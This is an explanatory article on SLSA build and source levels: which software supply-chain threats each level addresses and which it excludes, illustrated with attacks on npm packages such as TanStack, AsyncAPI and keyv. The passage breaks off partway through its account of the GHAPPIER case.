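# Supply-chain threats that SLSA build levels cover and those they exclude

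## What SLSA is and what a build level claims

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA ("salsa"), is a specification for grading how well software resists tampering between its developers and its users. It belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), and its contributors agree on the text by consensus. A build is the process that turns source code into the file a user installs. SLSA's build track has levels from Build L0 to Build L3, which grade how far a user can trust the record of a build.

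Reading the source code is not enough to rule out tampering. According to SLSA, the SolarWinds attackers compromised the build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build. The Codecov attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage bucket from which users downloaded the product. A careful review of the official source would not have revealed either attack. Examining build platforms by hand is slow and expensive, so SLSA has experts do this for a small number of platforms. Software then checks every file those platforms produce, which costs little.

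### One package from commit to installation

MyPackage is a fictional package used throughout the specification's examples. Its maintainers keep the source code in the repository good/my-package. When they accept a change, the repository stores it as a commit, a snapshot of the files. A hosted service such as GitHub Actions fetches the commit and follows the instructions in release.yml to build an archive, using a compiler and a library called libDep. The maintainers publish the archive on a registry, a public index like PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. When a user requests MyPackage by name, the registry returns whichever archive is currently listed under that name. MyPackage's supply chain is all of this, including the steps that produced and delivered libDep and the compiler.

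The archive is an artifact, which in SLSA means an immutable blob of data. The commit and the library are artifacts too, as a container image or a file of model weights would be. A digest is a cryptographic hash that identifies an artifact's exact bytes, so it no longer matches if anyone changes one byte. The name "MyPackage" doesn't identify exact bytes, because the registry can later point it at a new archive.

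An attestation is an authenticated statement about an artifact, usually a small signed file. It states its claims explicitly, and the signature only shows who issued it. A bare signature on an archive, by contrast, conveys a single fact, such as who made the archive or that it passed some test, and the signer and user have to agree beforehand which fact that is. The attestation that matters for the build track is provenance, which identifies the platform that built an artifact, the process the platform followed and the top-level inputs. For MyPackage, provenance would link the archive's digest to GitHub Actions, release.yml and a particular commit in good/my-package.

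Provenance describes how a build ran, and its list of inputs may be incomplete. People sometimes confuse it with a software bill of materials, which is more detailed and lists the components inside a product so that users can look up known vulnerabilities and licences.

Provenance is of little use without expectations, which are the values it must show for a given package, such as the source repository and build platform. Expectations apply to the package name, while provenance describes one artifact, so one set of expectations can cover many releases. The producer can declare them. In Go, the package name is the repository's address, so the main expectation, the source repository, is set automatically. A verifier can also use a policy called trust on first use, accepting the first release without prior expectations and raising an alert if these values differ in a later release.

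Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026) describes a public page that PyPI now provides for each project, where users can see whether a release file has SLSA provenance linking it to a source commit, a build platform and build instructions. PyPI also warns users when a release comes from a different repository or workflow than the previous version. Such a warning may mean only that an organisation has renamed itself, and a file without attestations is not necessarily malicious, since many older releases have none.

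The verifier can be the registry, the user's installer or a separate monitoring service. It checks the signature on the provenance against a list of trusted platforms and checks that the digest in the provenance matches the file. Then it compares the recorded platform, repository and build parameters with the expected values. Suppose an attacker copies the code to evil/my-package, adds a back door and builds it on GitHub Actions. The signature is genuine and the digest matches, but the verifier rejects the archive because the expected repository is good/my-package. If nobody runs this comparison, the attack succeeds at any build level.

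### The build model

SLSA treats a build as one execution on a platform that many users may share. The user who requests the build is the tenant, and the model treats the tenant as untrusted. This sounds harsh on the maintainers, who are usually the tenants, but a thief with a maintainer's password is a tenant as well. The component that starts builds and produces provenance is the control plane, which lies outside the tenant's control. A build then goes as follows:

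1. The tenant starts the build and passes external parameters, the top-level inputs that a verifier will later have to check. For MyPackage these include a reference to the source repository and the choice of release.yml.
2. The control plane interprets the parameters, fetches an initial set of inputs, sets up a build environment and starts the execution inside it.
3. The tenant's own steps run. They can do anything at all, including fetching further artifacts from the internet, and they end by producing one or more outputs.
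4. The control plane issues provenance that describes the process. This holds from Build L2 upwards. Build L1 also requires provenance, but the control plane need not be what generates it.

The term "build platform" covers all the hardware, software, people and organisations that users must trust for the build to run faithfully, not just the control plane. An administrator who can log in to the build machines is part of the platform, and so is the administrator's employer.

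SLSA uses "source" and "dependency" in two ways. In its model of the whole supply chain, source is an artifact that people directly wrote or reviewed, and SLSA traces the chain no further back. A dependency is any other artifact that goes into a build. The build model has no separate category for source. The address of good/my-package is an external parameter, and the commit that the platform fetches from it is a dependency, like libDep and the compiler.

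SLSA provenance records what a tenant asks for separately from what the build fetches. The tenant's requests are external parameters, which the verifier compares with expectations. At Build L3, the provenance must list all of them. Fetched artifacts go into a field named resolvedDependencies, whose completeness is "best effort" at every level through L3.

### What each build level requires

Build L0 requires nothing. SLSA intends it for development and test builds that run on the machine where someone made them.

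At Build L1, the producer follows a consistent build process, so that others can form expectations about it, and distributes provenance that identifies the output by its digest. The provenance may be incomplete, and it may be unsigned, which makes it trivial to forge. L1 can catch mistakes, such as a release accidentally built from a commit that never reached the official repository, but it is not designed to stop an adversary.

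Build L2 adds a signature and moves the build off people's own workstations. A hosted platform runs every step, and its control plane generates and signs the provenance, so editing the provenance afterwards invalidates the signature. The platform must also have some control that stops tenants from tampering with provenance during the build, but SLSA sets no minimum strength for it. Even a weak control can help, because the intended adversary is unsophisticated or has a job or legal position to lose. An employee who would need to mount a deliberate attack to get round the rule, even an easy one, may well decide against it. When GitHub introduced provenance for npm packages in 2023, SLSA described it as Build L2.

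Build L3 is meant to stop adversaries who are not deterred by the threat of dismissal, such as a determined insider at the producer, a thief with stolen credentials, or another tenant of the same platform. The platform must keep its signing key where the tenant's build steps cannot access it. It must also prevent builds, even of the same project, from influencing each other while they run, leaving anything behind for later builds, or adding false entries to a shared cache. Forging provenance should then require exploiting a vulnerability that is beyond the abilities of most adversaries. SLSA recommends L3 for most software releases, though it usually requires significant changes to an existing platform.

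L3 protects a well-intentioned build from outside interference, but it does not stop a producer from running a careless one. An L3 build can use the network freely and can hand work to a remote machine outside the platform's trust boundary. L3 also does not cover a malicious administrator of the build platform. The verifier has to decide which platforms to trust because of that risk, and may accept a platform only up to a lower level than it claims. In one of the specification's sample configurations, a builder claims L3 and the verifier accepts it only up to L2.

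The specification states the adversary's goal more formally. Suppose a build with external parameters *P* produces an artifact with hash *X*, and a build with different parameters *P′* produces an artifact with hash *Y*. The adversary wants provenance that falsely attributes *Y* to *P*. For MyPackage, *P* would be the official repository and workflow, and *Y* the archive with the back door. The build level measures how hard it is to obtain such provenance. At L1, editing the provenance in a text editor may be enough. L2 requires an attack on the platform, which may be easy, and L3 requires a hard one.

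"Build L3" is a fairly narrow claim. It means that a tenant would have had great difficulty faking the link between these external parameters and this file. It does not cover whether the parameters were good ones to build from.

### The threat model

Version 1.2 of the specification sorts threats by where in the supply chain they occur. Nine of the twelve categories are lettered A to I. The dependencies category has no letter because every dependency has its own threats A to I, and so do that dependency's dependencies. The cases in the last column come from SLSA.

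| Letter | Threat | Meaning | Known case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Producer | The producer deliberately ships harmful software, or otherwise does not deserve trust | SpySheriff, malicious software that posed as anti-spyware |
| B | Modifying the source | Someone without administrator rights gets an unauthorised change in through the normal process | SushiSwap: a contractor's commit redirected cryptocurrency |
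| C | Source code management | Someone alters the repository through an administrative interface or its infrastructure | PHP: an intruder added two commits on the project's own server |
| D | External build parameters | Someone builds from unofficial source or with unofficial parameters | The Great Suspender: the published software did not come from its purported source |
| E | Build process | Someone tampers with the output during the build, or gets false information into the provenance | SolarWinds |
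| F | Artifact publication | Someone uploads a package that does not reflect the official source | Codecov |
| G | Distribution channel | Someone changes the package on the registry or on its way to the user | A researcher ran package mirrors that could have served malicious files |
| H | Package selection | The user requests a package other than the one they meant | A malicious package with a name similar to Browserify |
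| I | Usage | The user runs the package in an unsafe way | Default credentials |
| None | Dependency | Someone compromises an artifact that the package depends on at build time | event-stream |
| None | Availability | Someone prevents others from reading the source and its history, or from building the package | Mimemagic: the producer withdrew the package without warning |
| None | Verification | Someone undermines the checks themselves, for example by editing the recorded expectations | None listed |

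The letters SLSA uses to label threats change meaning between versions, which can mislead anyone who reads older material. In the v0.1 edition of SLSA's *Threats and mitigations*, threat D is a compromised build process. In the v1.0 edition, *Threats & mitigations*, D is a compromised dependency and a compromised build process is E. In v1.2, D refers to external build parameters. The v1.2 text is also not fully consistent. Its chapter on verifying artifacts calls tampering in transit threat I, while its threat chapter lists it under G.

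### How the scope changed between versions

SLSA version 0.1, released in June 2021, had a single scale from SLSA 1 to SLSA 4 that combined source and build requirements. SLSA 4, for example, required two-person review of code changes. It also included several build requirements that have since been removed from the levels, such as complete lists of dependencies and builds without network access.

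SLSA (2023) announced version 1.0 as the first stable release on 19 April 2023. This version split the levels into tracks and kept only the build track. OpenSSF wrote of the release candidate that Build L1 to L3 roughly correspond to the old levels 1 to 3 without the source requirements. A project that claims Build L3 today is therefore claiming nothing about its source code, unlike one that claimed "SLSA 3" in 2022.

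Version 1.1 followed in April 2025 and mostly clarified the existing text. Version 1.2 came out on 24 November 2025 and brought source code back as a separate track with its own levels. The build and source tracks are independent, so a package can reach Build L3 while its source has a low level or none.

No version after 1.2 has been approved, and in November 2026 the draft pages of SLSA's *Tracks* still listed 1.2 as the current version. They also outlined two further tracks, one for the environment where a build runs and one for the intake of third-party dependencies. Both are working drafts, and SLSA's *Current activities* says the build environment requirements may change significantly.

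### Three possible verdicts on a threat

The v1.2 threat chapter labels many of its build threats with the lowest build level that addresses them, or with "expectations" where the defence is to compare provenance with expected values. These labels show where a defence exists, but they are less helpful for threats that the build track handles only partly or not at all. For those threats, it helps to ask what a diligent verifier would see.

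Some attacks leave a mismatch, such as a wrong repository, a wrong digest or a broken signature, and the artifact is *rejected at verification* if the verifier checks for that mismatch. The archive from evil/my-package is one example.

Other threats are *recorded but not judged*. Suppose an attacker slips malicious code into libDep before MyPackage's build fetches it. The provenance may accurately list libDep and its digest under resolvedDependencies, but no build level requires anyone to compare that entry with anything, so the archive passes. The entry can later help investigators find which builds fetched the bad copy, and the v1.0 threat page mentions listing build dependencies for this kind of forensic analysis. The practitioner slides *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* make a similar distinction, listing forged artifacts among the threats SLSA catches well and suspicious dependency paths among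 those it only helps to investigate. Since the dependency list is best effort, it may also omit libDep.

The remaining threats fall *outside the level*. For example, if a reviewer approves a disguised back door, it enters good/my-package through the official process. Every value in the provenance is then true and expected, so nothing in it distinguishes this build from one without a back door.

Whether a threat is covered can depend on the build level. If an attacker edits the provenance to replace evil/my-package with good/my-package, a verifier that accepts unsigned L1 provenance cannot detect the change, but at L2 the signature check fails. Coverage can also depend on whether the verifier does more than the level requires, such as checking libDep against a list of approved digests. That extra check may be very worthwhile, but it is the verifier's protection, not part of what MyPackage's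 build level provides.

### What SLSA itself excludes

Code quality is one of three areas that SLSA lists as outside its scope. A build level doesn't show whether the developers followed secure coding practices, and a Build L3 platform will compile a program even if it is full of vulnerabilities.

SLSA also does not establish whether a producer is trustworthy. It can reduce the risk from a rogue insider at an organisation the user already trusts, but not the risk from an organisation that intends harm. The makers of SpySheriff could have published accurate L3 provenance for it. If a malicious producer works in open source, accurate provenance at least pushes the harmful behaviour into source code that outsiders can read. For closed source, SLSA offers no protection against a malicious producer, and users have to rely on the producer's reputation and legal exposure.

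The last exclusion is transitive trust. An artifact's level is independent of its dependencies' levels, and no single SLSA level covers them together. This is deliberate, so that projects can improve in parallel. Users can apply SLSA recursively by separately verifying the provenance of each dependency, then of that dependency's own dependencies, and so on. Without these checks, they may accept a Build L3 archive of MyPackage that contains a copy of libDep with no provenance.

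## Build and distribution threats that the build levels address

Threats D to G arise between an accepted commit and the file on the user's machine, which is the part of the supply chain that the build track addresses. A verifier can counter them by comparing values in the provenance with expected values, and the build platform can have controls that make those values hard to falsify. The comparison is possible from Build L1, where provenance first exists, but an attacker can easily defeat it without the platform's controls.

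### Building from the wrong inputs

In threat D, the attacker gets the build platform to build the wrong thing without compromising it. The platform still produces accurate provenance, which reveals the attack. SLSA describes five variants, and a verifier catches all of them by comparing the provenance with expectations.

| What the attacker does | What the verifier compares |
|---|---|
| Builds from an unofficial fork, a copy of the repository under another account | The source repository |
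| Builds from an unprotected branch of the official repository | The branch or tag, or whether the commit is reachable from the main branch |
| Sends the platform custom build steps instead of using the file in the repository | The location of the build instructions |
| Runs debug.yml instead of release.yml, or passes a compiler flag that inserts malicious behaviour | All the external parameters |
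| Downloads the official code, changes it locally and builds the changed copy | The source repository, because the platform records that it did not fetch from the official one |

In all five cases the comparison is possible at L1, but against an attacker who edits the unsigned provenance it works only from L2.

The compiler flag is harder to catch than the fork. Only Build L3 requires provenance to list every external parameter, so at a lower level the flag may not appear. The verifier also has to reject unexpected parameters, because one that checks only the repository and workflow will accept the malicious build.

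### Tampering with the build or its record

In threat E, the attacker tries to attach provenance with all the expected values to a file with the wrong contents. One way is to forge the values. If a platform generates provenance on the same machine that runs the tenant's build steps, a malicious step can record good/my-package as the source when the code came from evil/my-package. From Build L2, the control plane must generate this information, so the build machine cannot affect which repository is listed. A determined attacker might still break out of the build's container and reach the control plane's secrets, and L3 requires the platform to withstand that.

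The signing key is the most valuable of those secrets because anyone who steals it can sign provenance for any file without running a build. At L3, only the control plane can access the key.

Interference from another build is more subtle, because the provenance can stay accurate. If a platform runs several builds on one machine under the same user account, a malicious build can wait for MyPackage's build to start and swap its source files. The control plane has fetched and correctly recorded the official commit, but the compiler reads the swapped files. A malicious build can also replace a tool such as make with a tampered version that stays on the machine for the next build. L3 requires isolation between builds, which a platform can provide by giving each build its own virtual machine and a clean disk image.

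An attacker can similarly compromise a build through its cache, which stores compiled pieces of a program for later builds to reuse. In SLSA's example, an attacker compiles the file auth.cc with a flag that makes every access check succeed. If the cache identifies the result only by the digest of auth.cc, the next legitimate build reuses the compromised version. L3's rule against false cache entries is meant to prevent this.

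A verifier cannot detect a swapped source file or a poisoned cache from the provenance, because all its values are as expected. The only defence is isolation by the build platform, and the verifier has to know beforehand whether the platform isolates builds.

The specification is less clear about the owner of a build project, who may be able to log in to a running build to debug it. It labels this threat L2 and above, but its solution depends on an L3 requirement, so L3 is the safer reading. The provenance would have to include the owner's actions during the session among the external parameters, where they would not match expectations.

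### The TanStack attack

An attack on TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, put several of these techniques together on 11 May 2026. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes three steps:

1. One of TanStack's GitHub workflows ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with the repository's own permissions. The attacker proposed a change containing malicious code, and the workflow ran it.
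2. The code planted malicious files in a package cache that the official release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow loaded the cache, the planted code searched the build machine's memory and found an identity token, a short-lived credential showing which workflow is running. The attacker used it to publish to npm and to obtain valid signatures on the provenance.

The attacker published 84 malicious files across 42 packages. Their provenance listed the correct repository, workflow and builder, and did not differ from that of a genuine release.

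The SLSA project argues convincingly that the attack exploited gaps in Build L2 and was not a failure of L3, although several reports described the packages as having valid L3 attestations. npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2, which does not require isolation between builds or keep the signing identity away from the build steps. A platform that met L3 would have blocked the poisoned cache.

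The only anomaly was outside the provenance, in the status of the two workflow runs that published malicious packages. Both runs failed because a test step detected a problem after the stolen token was in use. Standard SLSA tools do not check whether a run succeeded, but an alert on releases from failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes.

npm's *Trusted publishers*, the registry's guide to publishing with these tokens, still claims that they cannot be extracted or reused. The attacker extracted one from memory. The guide's sample release workflow does turn package caching off, with a comment never to use it in release builds.

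### Replacing the file after the build

An attacker who can upload files to the registry may not need to tamper with the build. SLSA calls this threat F and considers it the most direct because it is the easiest to carry out. The simplest version is to upload a malicious archive with no provenance, which a verifier stops at L1 by rejecting anything that lacks provenance. An attacker can also build on a platform that the producer does not use, perhaps one with weaker security. The verifier catches this by comparing the builder with the expected one.

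An attacker can also add a back door to the official archive and upload it with the original provenance. A verifier can detect the change because the file's digest no longer matches the one in the provenance. SLSA labels this check L1, but at L1 the provenance is unsigned, so the attacker can write the new digest into it. The signature at L2 lets the verifier detect that edit.

Threat G covers the same substitutions after the registry has accepted the package, either in the registry's storage or on the way to the user. The checks are nearly the same, but the user's own software has to run them, because verification at upload can't detect a file that someone replaces later.

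The registry can issue a verification summary attestation, a signed statement that it has already verified a package, so that each user doesn't have to repeat all the comparisons. The user's installer then checks who signed the summary, whether its digest matches the file, and which package it is for. The last check is easy to overlook, but without it an attacker could upload repo/evil-package, receive a genuine summary for it, and substitute both the file and the summary for those of repo/my-package. The signature and digest would be correct, and only the package address in the summary would be wrong.

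The Codecov attack is a clear example of threat F because the official build had not produced the malicious file in Codecov's download bucket. If Codecov had published signed provenance and users had required it, Build L2 would have been enough for them to reject the file. The attacker could only have offered it with no provenance, with the official provenance, which would have listed a different digest, or with provenance from another build, which would have listed the wrong source or builder.

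The users would have had to run the check, however, because the bucket accepted the upload as legitimate. They would also have needed to get the expected repository and builder from outside the bucket, because the attacker could have replaced a file listing them there.

### One verification, four malicious uploads

Suppose a registry has recorded that MyPackage comes from good/my-package and that GitHub Actions builds it. It accepts GitHub Actions as a builder at L2. The digest cannot be a fixed expectation, since each release has a new one, so the registry computes the digest of the uploaded file and compares it with the digest in the provenance. Four malicious archives arrive:

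| Upload | Signature | Builder | Repository | Digest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An archive that GitHub Actions built from evil/my-package | Valid | Matches | **Differs** | Matches | Rejected |
| An archive from a weaker platform, which the attacker has exploited so that its provenance lists good/my-package | Valid | **Differs** | Matches | Matches | Rejected |
| The official archive with a back door added afterwards, with its original provenance | Valid | Matches | Matches | **Differs** | Rejected |
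| An archive from the official workflow, after the attacker poisoned its cache | Valid | Matches | Matches | Matches | Accepted |

All four uploads have validly signed provenance, so a verifier that checks only for that would accept them. They would also reach users if there were no verifier.

The registry could address the poisoned cache by requiring an L3 builder. But that rule would also reject every genuine release of MyPackage from the L2 builder, so the maintainers would first have to move to a platform that meets L3.

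An attack on Red Hat's npm packages shows that provenance offers little protection when it isn't checked. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*, the attacker published malicious versions of 32 packages within 72 seconds on 1 June 2026. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that the attacker used a compromised maintainer account to put a counterfeit release workflow on short-lived branches and published from there. The packages had valid SLSA provenance and npm accepted them, while the protected main branch was untouched.

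This is the unofficial branch case from threat D. npm provenance includes the branch a workflow ran on, so a verifier that required releases to come from main could have rejected the packages. npm itself could not check the branch, because its publishing configuration has fields only for the repository and the workflow's filename. A maintainer can tie publishing to a GitHub environment, which can require someone's approval.

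npm users cannot simply refuse every package without provenance either. The registry does not generate it for packages from private repositories or for those published through the build service CircleCI, and maintainers can turn it off. A more practical rule is to require provenance for each package that has had it before.

### When a repository name changes hands

A verifier can run every comparison correctly and still accept the wrong repository. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* described such a case, which researchers at Bloom Security found on npm.

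Trusted Publishing lets maintainers release packages without storing a long-lived password or token. They tell npm which GitHub repository and workflow file may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, and npm compares the token with the stored configuration. That configuration identified the repository by name, such as good/my-package. The token also includes GitHub's permanent numeric IDs for the repository and its owner, but npm did not check them.

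Suppose MyPackage's maintainers set up Trusted Publishing for good/my-package, then rename their account from "good" to "better" before making a release through Trusted Publishing. If the old name becomes available, an attacker can register it, create a repository called my-package and add a workflow named release.yml. npm will then accept the attacker's releases. Their provenance is accurate and validly signed, because GitHub Actions built them from a repository called good/my-package.

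Any verifier that still expects good/my-package will accept them too. Help Net Security advises users to check that the provenance lists the repository the project is supposed to come from, but this helps only users who know the maintainers have moved. A higher build level would not have helped, since an L3 platform would record the same name.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages that together had over a million downloads a month. It carried out the full attack on a package of its own, but does not know whether any attacker exploited the flaw. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), npm ignored the permanent IDs only until a repository first published successfully, so the attack worked only on configurations that nobody had yet used. GitHub retires the names of some frequently copied repositories,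 and Bloom excluded those from its count.

GitHub, which owns npm, received Bloom's report on 6 June and announced a fix on 2 October. A new configuration now expires unless it is used to publish within 48 hours. The first publication ties the configuration to the repository's permanent ID, so a later owner of the name cannot use it. An attacker could still claim a name that the maintainers give up during those 48 hours, but unused configurations no longer stay open for months. GitHub did not say in its statement whether the fix also bound configurations that had published before the change. The Hacker News' account suggests that npm was already checking the IDs for those. Bloom reports the same weakness in npm's connection to GitLab, another code hosting service.

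Seth Michael Larson of the Python Software Foundation had already warned about the danger of reusable names in guidance for package registries, last updated in May 2025. He recommended that registries let maintainers enter a name, then look up its permanent ID and store it with the configuration. GitHub (2026) had also announced in April that it would add permanent IDs to the main identity field of its tokens for new repositories, because a new owner of a recycled name might gain access to the previous owner's cloud services. But IDs in a token protect a package only if the registry compares them with stored ones.

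SLSA's list of threats includes an attacker who edits the verifier's recorded expectations, and the remedy is to have two people approve each change. This doesn't quite cover the npm case, where the recorded name stayed the same while the repository behind it changed, so there was no edit to review. An expectation that includes the permanent ID avoids this problem, although some values have no such ID. Larson gives the workflow's filename as an example.

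### When the build platform itself is compromised

SolarWinds, SLSA's example of threat E, is a much harder case than Codecov. A build platform with an implant like the one used against SolarWinds can still produce ordinary provenance. Its control plane fetches the official commit, records it correctly, and signs a digest of whatever the build produces. The resulting file would pass every check in the table of uploads, as the poisoned cache did.

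Build L3 does not cover an attacker with administrator access to the build platform. The specification assigns this threat to "verification" instead of a build level. Users should accept provenance only from platforms they trust to control their administrators, for example by requiring two people to approve sensitive actions and by keeping audit logs. The build levels depend on the platform being trustworthy, so a high level is not evidence that it is.

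L3 might still have made the SolarWinds attack more difficult, depending on how the implant got in and how it survived. If it arrived through one tenant's build and stayed on the machine, that would violate L3's isolation requirements, and a platform that started every build on a clean machine would have removed it. But if the attackers had administrator rights, they could have added the implant to the disk image used to create those machines, and each new build would have started with a copy of it.

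The protection L3 offers also depends on who runs the build platform. An intruder with full control of a company's network is effectively a platform administrator if the company operates its own build servers. If another organisation runs the platform, the same intruder is a tenant, and L3 is meant to resist hostile tenants. L3 does not guarantee that the platform is run by a separate organisation, because a producer can run a hosted platform itself.

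A second, independent build offers better evidence. SLSA suggests that other parties rebuild a package from the same source on their own infrastructure. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes, an implant on one platform produces a file that differs from the one built on the other. To avoid detection, attackers would have to compromise both platforms in the same way. Outsiders cannot rebuild a product whose source is closed, but the company that makes it can.

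### Why L3 depends on a well-intentioned build

Suppose MyPackage's release.yml downloads an installation script from a website and runs it. Whoever controls the website can control the contents of MyPackage. On an L3 platform, no other build can interfere, the signing key is safe, and the provenance correctly lists good/my-package and release.yml. The archive can still contain a back door, because running the script is part of the official build.

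The platform cannot prevent this because it cannot check the build against what the maintainers intended. Many builds normally download and run scripts, and a malicious download looks much like a legitimate one. According to SLSA, L3 guarantees only that the platform faithfully turned the source code into a package.

The same limit applies to the TanStack attack. An L3 platform would have blocked the poisoned cache, but it would not have stopped the workflow from running outsiders' code with the repository's permissions. That mistake is outside SLSA's scope, and attackers can also use it to steal publishing credentials. If the release workflow itself had run an outsider's code, isolation between builds would not have helped, and the malicious package could have had valid L3 provenance.

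Reaching L3 can also change whom users have to trust. On GitHub, developers currently reach it by calling a shared build workflow instead of writing their own. This makes it harder for any one developer to tamper with a build, but whoever controls the shared workflow can affect every project that uses it.

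## Malicious source code that receives valid provenance

SLSA separates build integrity from source integrity. Build integrity means that a package is built from the correct, unmodified source and dependencies according to the producer's instructions, and stays unchanged between stages. Source integrity means that the source code reflects the producer's intent, went through the producer's expected process, and stayed unchanged after acceptance. The producer is the organisation, so a maintainer who has permission to commit still violates source integrity by adding a back door that the rest of the project doesn't want.

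The build track covers only build integrity. An attacker who can commit to good/my-package doesn't need to falsify provenance, because the official build will produce a malicious file once a malicious commit is on the main branch. Even a flawless L3 platform will sign an accurate record of that build. A verifier finds nothing wrong, and unlike in the npm repository-name flaw, the repository is the real one.

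### Threats A, B and C

Users can judge the risk of threat A, a malicious producer, by little more than the producer's reputation and legal exposure. SLSA adds that someone is more likely to notice bad code in an open-source project with many engaged users. None of this helps much in SLSA's own example, where a producer with a good reputation suddenly turns malicious.

Threat B covers changes made through the official process but against the producer's intent. The simplest method is to push a commit to the main branch without review. An attacker can also get harmless code approved and replace it before the merge, or propose two commits, one that adds malicious code and one that removes it. A reviewer who looks at both together sees no net change, but the malicious commit enters the official history. Attackers can also exploit exceptions to the rules. For example, if a project accepts documentation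 without review, someone can submit an executable named help.md and later trick a user into running it.

In threat C, the attacker attacks through an administrative interface or the servers that host the code. One of SLSA's examples is an employee of a hosting service who sends malicious source for MyPackage to one build platform and the normal source to everyone else. A Git commit's identifier is a hash of its contents, so accurate provenance would list a commit that isn't in the public repository, but someone would have to look for it there to notice. SLSA leaves this kind of abuse to the verifier, who decides whether to trust the host. SLSA does not currently address attackers who exploit a vulnerability in the host's software.

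The boundary between threats B and C is unclear. SLSA defines B as the work of someone without administrator privileges, yet its examples of B include a repository administrator who turns off branch protection, pushes a change, and turns the protection back on.

### The source track levels

SLSA's source track grades how a project accepts changes. Many of its requirements apply to the source control system, a service such as GitHub that hosts the repository and enforces its rules.

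| Level | What it requires | Examples of attacks it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Source L1 | A version control system holds the code, so each revision has a fixed identity | None in SLSA's threat list |
| Source L2 | Nobody can rewrite a branch's history, and the source control system issues records of who changed what and when | Releasing from a malicious commit and then erasing it; moving a release tag to malicious code |
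| Source L3 | The source control system continuously enforces the rules that the organisation has chosen for its protected branches | Skipping a required test |
| Source L4 | Two trusted persons agree to every change to a protected branch | Pushing directly to the main branch; changing code after its approval |

A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an automated reviewer doesn't count as one of the two trusted people. The levels also don't cover revisions made before the project adopted them, so an old back door can remain in a repository that now meets Source L4.

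The source control system records each revision's level in a signed summary, which a verifier can check much as an installer checks a registry's summary of a package. The v1.2 text lists the level values this summary may contain but stops at Source L3, presumably by oversight, so verifiers have no standard value for Source L4.

### AsyncAPI: a stolen bot credential

AsyncAPI is an open-source project that maintains a format for describing how programs exchange messages. On 14 July 2026, an attacker flooded its generator repository with spam proposals and hid a malicious one among them. According to AsyncAPI's post-mortem, a workflow ran the malicious proposal's code with access to the repository's secrets, much as TanStack's had, and leaked the credential of asyncapi-bot. This automation account had administrative access across the organisation. According to The Hacker News, researchers at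 the security company Wiz said someone had demonstrated the flaw in April. A fix was still waiting to be merged in July.

The maintainers found the malicious proposal at 06:09 UTC but did not revoke the bot's credential until 08:40. In between, the attacker pushed commits to release branches in two repositories. The official workflows published automatically, without human approval, when a commit message started with a prefix such as "fix:". They released five malicious versions of four packages, and the malicious code ran as soon as a program loaded an affected package.

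The provenance correctly listed AsyncAPI's repositories, its release workflows and the commits they built. A verifier that checked the repository, workflow and builder would have accepted all five versions. A verifier that accepted releases only from the master branch would have rejected the three generator packages, which came from a branch called next. It would still have accepted version 6.11.2 of @asyncapi/specs, which came from master.

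AsyncAPI puts the exposure at 4 hours and 20 minutes from the first malicious push. The first package reached npm 12 minutes after that push, so no malicious version was available for more than about 4 hours and 8 minutes. Raj and Misal (2026), in *How Unprotected Release Branches Let Attackers Compromise AsyncAPI*, found 2.7 million downloads of @asyncapi/specs in one week before the attack, many of them through packages that depend on it. That figure covers all versions and doesn't show how many people installed the malicious one.

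Raj and Misal, writing before npm had removed the packages, blamed unprotected release branches. AsyncAPI says the attacker bypassed the protections because they did not apply to administrators. In either case, Source L2 would have stopped the attacker from rewriting a branch to hide traces, which happened before the releases, but it would not have stopped an ordinary push. Source L3 would have helped only if AsyncAPI had chosen a rule that blocked the push.

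Source L4 would have blocked the attack only if GitHub had prevented the bot from using its administrative rights to switch off the review rule and AsyncAPI had not exempted the bot from review. The specification gives conflicting guidance on such exemptions. Its requirements allow a permanent one for a "trusted robot", whose identity and code no single person can influence, but its threat chapter recommends two-person review even for changes by robots. An account that anyone could use after stealing one credential hardly fits the definition of a trusted robot.

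### keyv: a stolen maintainer account

keyv is a storage and caching library for JavaScript with roughly 127 million downloads a week. On 4 August 2026, someone using the GitHub account of its maintainer, Jared Wray, pushed malicious code directly to the main branch. Cycode, a security company, dates the push to 09:02 UTC and the first malicious npm release to 09:35. Malicious versions of related packages followed within the hour. NopalCyber's *Shai-Hulud Resurgence* (2026) confirms that the releases went through the projects' own GitHub Actions pipeline and had valid SLSA provenance.

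Nobody has confirmed how the attacker took over the account, but maintainers of popular packages are frequent targets. Adventures in Nodeland, a blog by a Node.js maintainer, describes a campaign in which strangers asked such maintainers to install "review software" from a direct download link.

For keyv, a verifier would have found the expected repository, workflow and builder. The malicious commit was also on the main branch, so the branch rule that could have stopped Red Hat's malicious packages would not have helped. Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) identified 11 malicious releases among Wray's packages. npm still installed eight of them by default at 11:16 UTC, 101 minutes after the first one appeared.

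The malware belonged to Shai-Hulud, a family of worms that steal publishing credentials and use them to infect more packages. This was the family's fourth wave, and estimates of its size vary. According to a comparison by Corgea, Endor Labs counted 384 affected packages, while SafeDep and Aikido each counted at least 444. A column in SC Media reports more than 1,280 packages, but that may be a count of malicious versions, since Endor Labs found 1,136 of those and Aikido found 1,381.

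Not all of these packages are cases of malicious source with valid provenance. According to OSV, a public vulnerability database, the worm used stolen npm identities to republish packages, including through trusted publishing. If it uploaded a package with a stolen token, outside the official workflow, that was threat F, and a verifier could have rejected the package for lacking the expected provenance.

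Source L4 is the only level that would reliably have stopped the original push to keyv. Wray's account could have proposed the change, but a second trusted person would have had to approve it. If Wray was the only person with authority to approve changes, keyv could not have met Source L4.

### GHAPPIER: a rewritten release workflow

The attack that spread the GHAPPIER malware was much smaller, and the attacker also changed the release process. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of an investigation by the security company CloudSEK, someone used the @dforge-core/dforge-mcp maintainer's account for 105 minutes on 9 September 2026. The attacker could push to the main branch. CloudSEK suspects that malware on a developer's machine gave them this access but could not confirm it.

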